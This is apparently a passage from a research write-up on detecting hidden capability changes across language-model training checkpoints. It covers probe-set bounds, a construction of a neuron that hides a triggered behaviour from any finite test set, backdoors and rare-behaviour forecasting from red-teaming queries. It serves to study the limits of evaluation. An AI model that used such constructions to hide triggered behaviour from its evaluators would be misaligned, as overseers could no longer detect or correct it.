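Suppose the trigger appears in one in a million test inputs but in half the inputs in real use, and *L* is 1. After 100,000 tests, the bound is 0.125 × 0.905 = 0.11. The tests would probably contain no trigger, so a safe model and an unsafe one would produce the same results.

The bound describes the worst case, and many skills will matter on both kinds of text. But a skill that is rare on the Pile might be common in conversations with a chatbot, so researchers should always state which distribution the frequencies in a bounded claim apply to.

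### Two models that agree on every probe item

For any finite probe set, we can build two models that make identical predictions on every item but differ on other inputs. One way is to attach an artificial neuron to a trained model. The neuron computes a weighted sum of the model's internal values, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise.

Suppose we run the probe set through the model and the neuron's largest weighted sum at any position is 3.2, while on some other text the sum reaches 5. If we set the constant to −4, the neuron outputs 0 everywhere on the probe set and 1 where the sum reaches 5. We then make two copies of the model, one in which the neuron's output has no effect and one in which an output of 1 adds 10 to the score of a particular token, multiplying that token's odds by about 22,000.

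If these copies were consecutive checkpoints, the model would have changed abruptly, but its loss, accuracy and every other statistic based on its predictions on the probe set would be exactly the same. Statistics based on SGLD would also miss the change if the sampled weight changes were too small to switch the neuron on. Adding items to the probe set doesn't help, because the same construction works with a higher threshold as long as some text outside the set exceeds it.

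Choosing each item based on earlier results doesn't solve the problem either. Srivastava considers triggers placed at random, where each input is a trigger with probability ε. With any testing strategy, the probability that *m* queries find a trigger is at most *m*ε. For 10,000 queries and a trigger rate of one in a million, this bound is 1%. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the problem to software testing, where a passed test places no constraint on paths it didn't exercise.

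The construction shows that a finite probe set can't prove there are no hidden transitions, but it doesn't show that they are likely. Nothing in ordinary training is designed to hide transitions from the probe set, because training has no access to it. People do deliberately train models with hidden triggers, and Srivastava cites such backdoors as real examples of the problem. In ordinary training, the more realistic case is a neuron that responds only to rare text, since a modest probe set could easily omit that text by chance.

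### Do shared circuits reveal unprobed changes?

The best argument against worrying about such cases is that, unlike the artificial neuron, real skills are not isolated. The circuits for different tasks often share components. If learning a new skill changes a shared component, predictions may also change on text that doesn't require the skill. A broad probe set might then show a transition that none of its items directly test.

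Several studies have found components that are shared across tasks or prompt styles. In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026), separate searches for the heads involved in different relation tasks didn't return identical sets, but they repeatedly found a strong component that worked across tasks. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026), an average of 73% of the task-related heads of one type were the same whether the prompt used instructions or another style. This is good evidence that rewording a probe wouldn't usually hide a skill. But unrelated tasks often used different heads, and an unprobed skill is more like an unrelated task than a reworded one.

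Other results are less favourable. *K-MSHC* (2025) finds that the attention heads that matter most for different tasks in Gemma-9B overlap very little. In Adam and colleagues' small transformer, which learned addition and division, the losses on the two tasks had almost no covariance.

Even a shared component may do different things for different tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) identifies 17 components shared by all the task circuits it examines in Llama-3.2-3B. Only three are attention heads, and one of those mostly attends to the marker at the beginning of the text. The other 14 are MLP blocks, large parts of the network that process each position separately and can hold many unrelated features, so two tasks could use the same block without sharing any features. According to *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026), a shared head may also respond to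 different facts and affect later components differently depending on the task.

Almost all of this evidence comes from finished models, which don't show when their circuits formed. A circuit that two skills share at the end of training may have formed for one of them long before the model learned the other. The model might then need only a small new connection to learn the second skill, and its predictions for the first would stay the same.

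Evidence from training is mixed. Induction heads affect so much text that their formation was visible on the ordinary loss curve, but the same transition didn't show in the random first halves of Lee and colleagues' synthetic sequences. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) supports the idea that specialised training can leave broader signs inside a model. However, pretraining mixes many subjects in every batch, so the traces of any one skill would be harder to separate than those left by finetuning on one narrow subject.

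*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) concludes that researchers shouldn't assume either reuse or its absence in a new setting. A direct test would take several known transitions, remove all text that requires the associated skill from the probe set, and check whether the remaining text still shows a change when each transition occurs. The fraction of transitions detected this way would indicate how much shared circuits protect against missing one. Until someone runs this test, circuit sharing is a reason to use a broad probe set, but it can't support a claim that no transition occurred.

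### Forecasting rare behaviours

In safety testing, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) studies rare behaviours with relatively few samples. It estimates the probability that each query produces a certain behaviour, even if the query never does so during testing, and then extrapolates from the riskiest queries. The method assumes that −log $Q(n)$ follows a power law in *n*, where $Q(n)$ is the probability exceeded by one query in *n*. Each tenfold increase in *n* therefore multiplies −log $Q(n)$ by the same factor.

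Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 queries have a probability of at least 0.001 and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have a probability of at least 0.01. The values of −log *Q* are 6.9 and 4.6, so −log *Q* is multiplied by 2/3 when the queries are ten times rarer. For the riskiest 1 in 10,000 queries, the forecast for −log *Q* is 4.6 × 2/3 = 3.07, which is a probability of 0.05. For the riskiest 1 in 100,000, the forecast probability is 0.13.

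Jones and colleagues tried to elicit instructions for making dangerous substances from four Claude models. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability of success for any single query among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method. The forecasts rely on only the ten highest probabilities in each sample, so they can vary considerably between samples.

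*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) instead estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. To estimate how often a model gives an extremely long response, the method might start with 100 random prompts and keep the 10 with the longest responses. It would then generate variations of those prompts, accepting only those whose responses are at least as long as the shortest of the 10, until it had 100 prompts again. If 30 prompts exceeded the target length after three such rounds, the estimate would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0003. Direct sampling would take about 3,300 prompts on average to find one such response.

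The estimates differed considerably between prompt distributions, so Eshra and colleagues present them as a way to compare models under controlled conditions, not as estimates of how often the behaviour would occur in real use.

Researchers could adapt both methods to checkpoints. For example, the probability of a correct answer may rise on the most favourable prompts well before the model reliably gives that answer. But both methods require a named behaviour and a way to score it. *PosteriorBench* (2026) has the same requirement. It compares methods for generating realistic examples of a specified behaviour, and found that no earlier training method beat a simple baseline that collects real examples by repeated sampling and finetunes the model on them. These techniques can extend a bounded claim to much rarer events, but only for behaviours that someone has thought to define.

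### Rotating and stratified probes

A researcher could cover more text without scoring all of it at every checkpoint by using a new sample for each interval between checkpoints. Pythia's public checkpoints have 153 intervals between them, so 10,000 new tokens per interval would total about 1.5 million. By the 3/*p* rule, that many tokens would probably include a skill used on only 1 token in 510,000. But a sudden change happens within one interval, and the 10,000 tokens for that interval would reliably cover only skills used on at least 1 token in 3,300.

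Saved checkpoints offer a better way to use the extra text. Comparing a checkpoint from before a lasting change with one from after it reveals the change, even if the two are far apart. Scoring the full 1.5 million tokens at a few widely spaced checkpoints could therefore identify groups of tokens whose scores have improved. The researcher could then score only those tokens at intermediate checkpoints, halving the interval each time. Locating a change among 153 checkpoints would take about eight steps. This would miss changes that appear and disappear between the widely spaced checkpoints.

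A stratified probe set divides text into groups, such as code, legal documents and dialogue, and reports a statistic for each. If a skill is used on 1 token in 1,000 overall but 1 in 10 within a group, measuring that group separately reduces the number of tokens needed for an expected fall of three standard errors from 562,500 to 56. The fall is also 0.2 nats instead of 0.002, so ordinary improvement is less likely to hide it.

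The drawback of stratification is that it produces more false alarms. With 100 groups and 153 intervals, it requires 15,300 comparisons, and about 41 of them would exceed three standard errors by chance. A second sample from the same groups would remove most of these. Stratification also helps only when the groups separate text that needs the skill from text that doesn't, since a skill spread evenly across all sources would be as diluted as before.

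### Comparing outputs without a scoring rule

Another option is to measure any change in a model's output, whether or not it is an improvement. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, adapted such a method from physics. They give the same prompt to models from either side of a point in training, and measure how easily an ideal classifier could tell the two sets of responses apart. If *P* and *Q* are the probabilities of a response before and after that point, their main measure is equal to

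$$D=\frac{1}{2}\sum_x\frac{\left(P(x)-Q(x)\right)^2}{P(x)+Q(x)}$$

*D* ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no responses in common. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and the only other response is "no", *D* is 0.17. *D* doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so it can detect changes that don't affect accuracy.

Arnold and colleagues applied this to Pythia checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, using 20 passages of web text and seven very short prompts, such as "I", "?" and an empty prompt. Both sets showed a large change at the start of training and another near step 80,000. When they compared single neighbouring checkpoints, the short prompts also gave clear peaks near steps 20,000 and 40,000. The peaks near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000 came from isolated checkpoints where the model's output changed severely before returning almost to normal,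 so they don't mark lasting transitions.

Some peaks appeared at different times for different prompts, so the method still needs a probe set, although it doesn't need a scoring rule. Twenty-seven prompts with ten-token responses cover very little of what a model can do. Arnold and colleagues suggest automatically monitoring many prompts on different topics, which would amount to a stratified probe set without separate tests for each skill.

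Researchers can also measure a model's internal states without a scoring rule. In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 96 long documents through 19 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B. In each layer, they measured how far a document's internal states were from those of other documents and how many directions the states varied along within the document. Early in training, between steps 256 and 512, most states in the deeper layers moved into the region typical of trained models. This change was large and general. The measures would be much less sensitive to a skill that affects a few tokens, because they average over whole documents.

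### Statistics computed from weights alone

The artificial neuron would go undetected with any probe set that fails to activate it, but the change in its connection is visible in the weights. Statistics computed from the weights alone need no text, so they avoid dilution and don't require choosing a text distribution.

Arnold and colleagues compared histograms of the weights in individual attention layers and found rapid changes at roughly 20,000, 40,000, 50,000 and 80,000 steps, depending on the layer. A histogram ignores the position of each weight, so swapping the values of two weights could change the model's behaviour without changing the histogram.

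Wang, Tang and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, instead measured how well recent weight changes predict the next ones. One statistic is the share of weights that keep moving in the same direction, which would be about 50% if directions were random. In Pythia-70M, this share fell below 50% for the large weight matrices, and other measures showed predictable groups of attention weights that shifted between layers. These results locate events by layer and component type, but the paper doesn't claim to identify the skills involved. The measurements also begin at step 7,000, well after induction heads form.

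*Finite-Size Gradient Transport in Large Language Model Pretraining* (Wang and Du, 2026) bases its statistic on a simulated chain reaction among the weight changes between two Pythia checkpoints, which are placed on a random network. The largest changes pass part of their value to their neighbours, which may push those neighbours over a threshold too. Wang and Du measure how the total activity grows with model size. In earlier work on small artificial tasks, the growth exponent crossed 1 near the point where models began to generalise. In real pretraining, it stayed close to 1 after the start, with no sharp crossings.

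That result is poor evidence that pretraining has no transitions. The exponent comes from a fit across five model sizes at the same step, so the fit would blur a transition that happens at different steps in different sizes. The exponent also summarises all the weights in a model, and a new skill may involve only a few of them.

A large weight change can also leave every prediction unchanged, because many weight settings give the same function. The only absolute guarantee is the trivial one that two checkpoints with identical weights make identical predictions on all text.

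Weight statistics generally don't identify which skill changed, but the readout is a partial exception because each of its rows belongs to a particular token. He and colleagues tracked when Pythia's readout reorganises and also tested whether its rows could be used to sort words into 35 categories of meaning, such as animals. In Pythia-160M, median accuracy rose from 50% (chance level) at the start of training to 87% at the end, and all 35 categories had become distinguishable by step 1,000. This test identifies what the rows encode without running any text through the model, but it requires a list of word categories, and He and colleagues still needed text to find out how the changes affected behaviour.

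For other components, researchers could use the weights to decide where to search for a skill. Suppose one attention head changes unusually fast between two checkpoints. A researcher could put its old weights back into the newer checkpoint, run a large and varied collection of text through both versions, and rank the tokens by how much their loss differs. The most affected tokens would suggest what the head had learned, and ranking tokens individually would keep large differences on a few of them from being hidden in an average. The old weights may not work properly with the rest of the newer model, so some tokens would be affected because of this mismatch. The collection must also include text that requires the skill, so the 3/*p* bound still applies.
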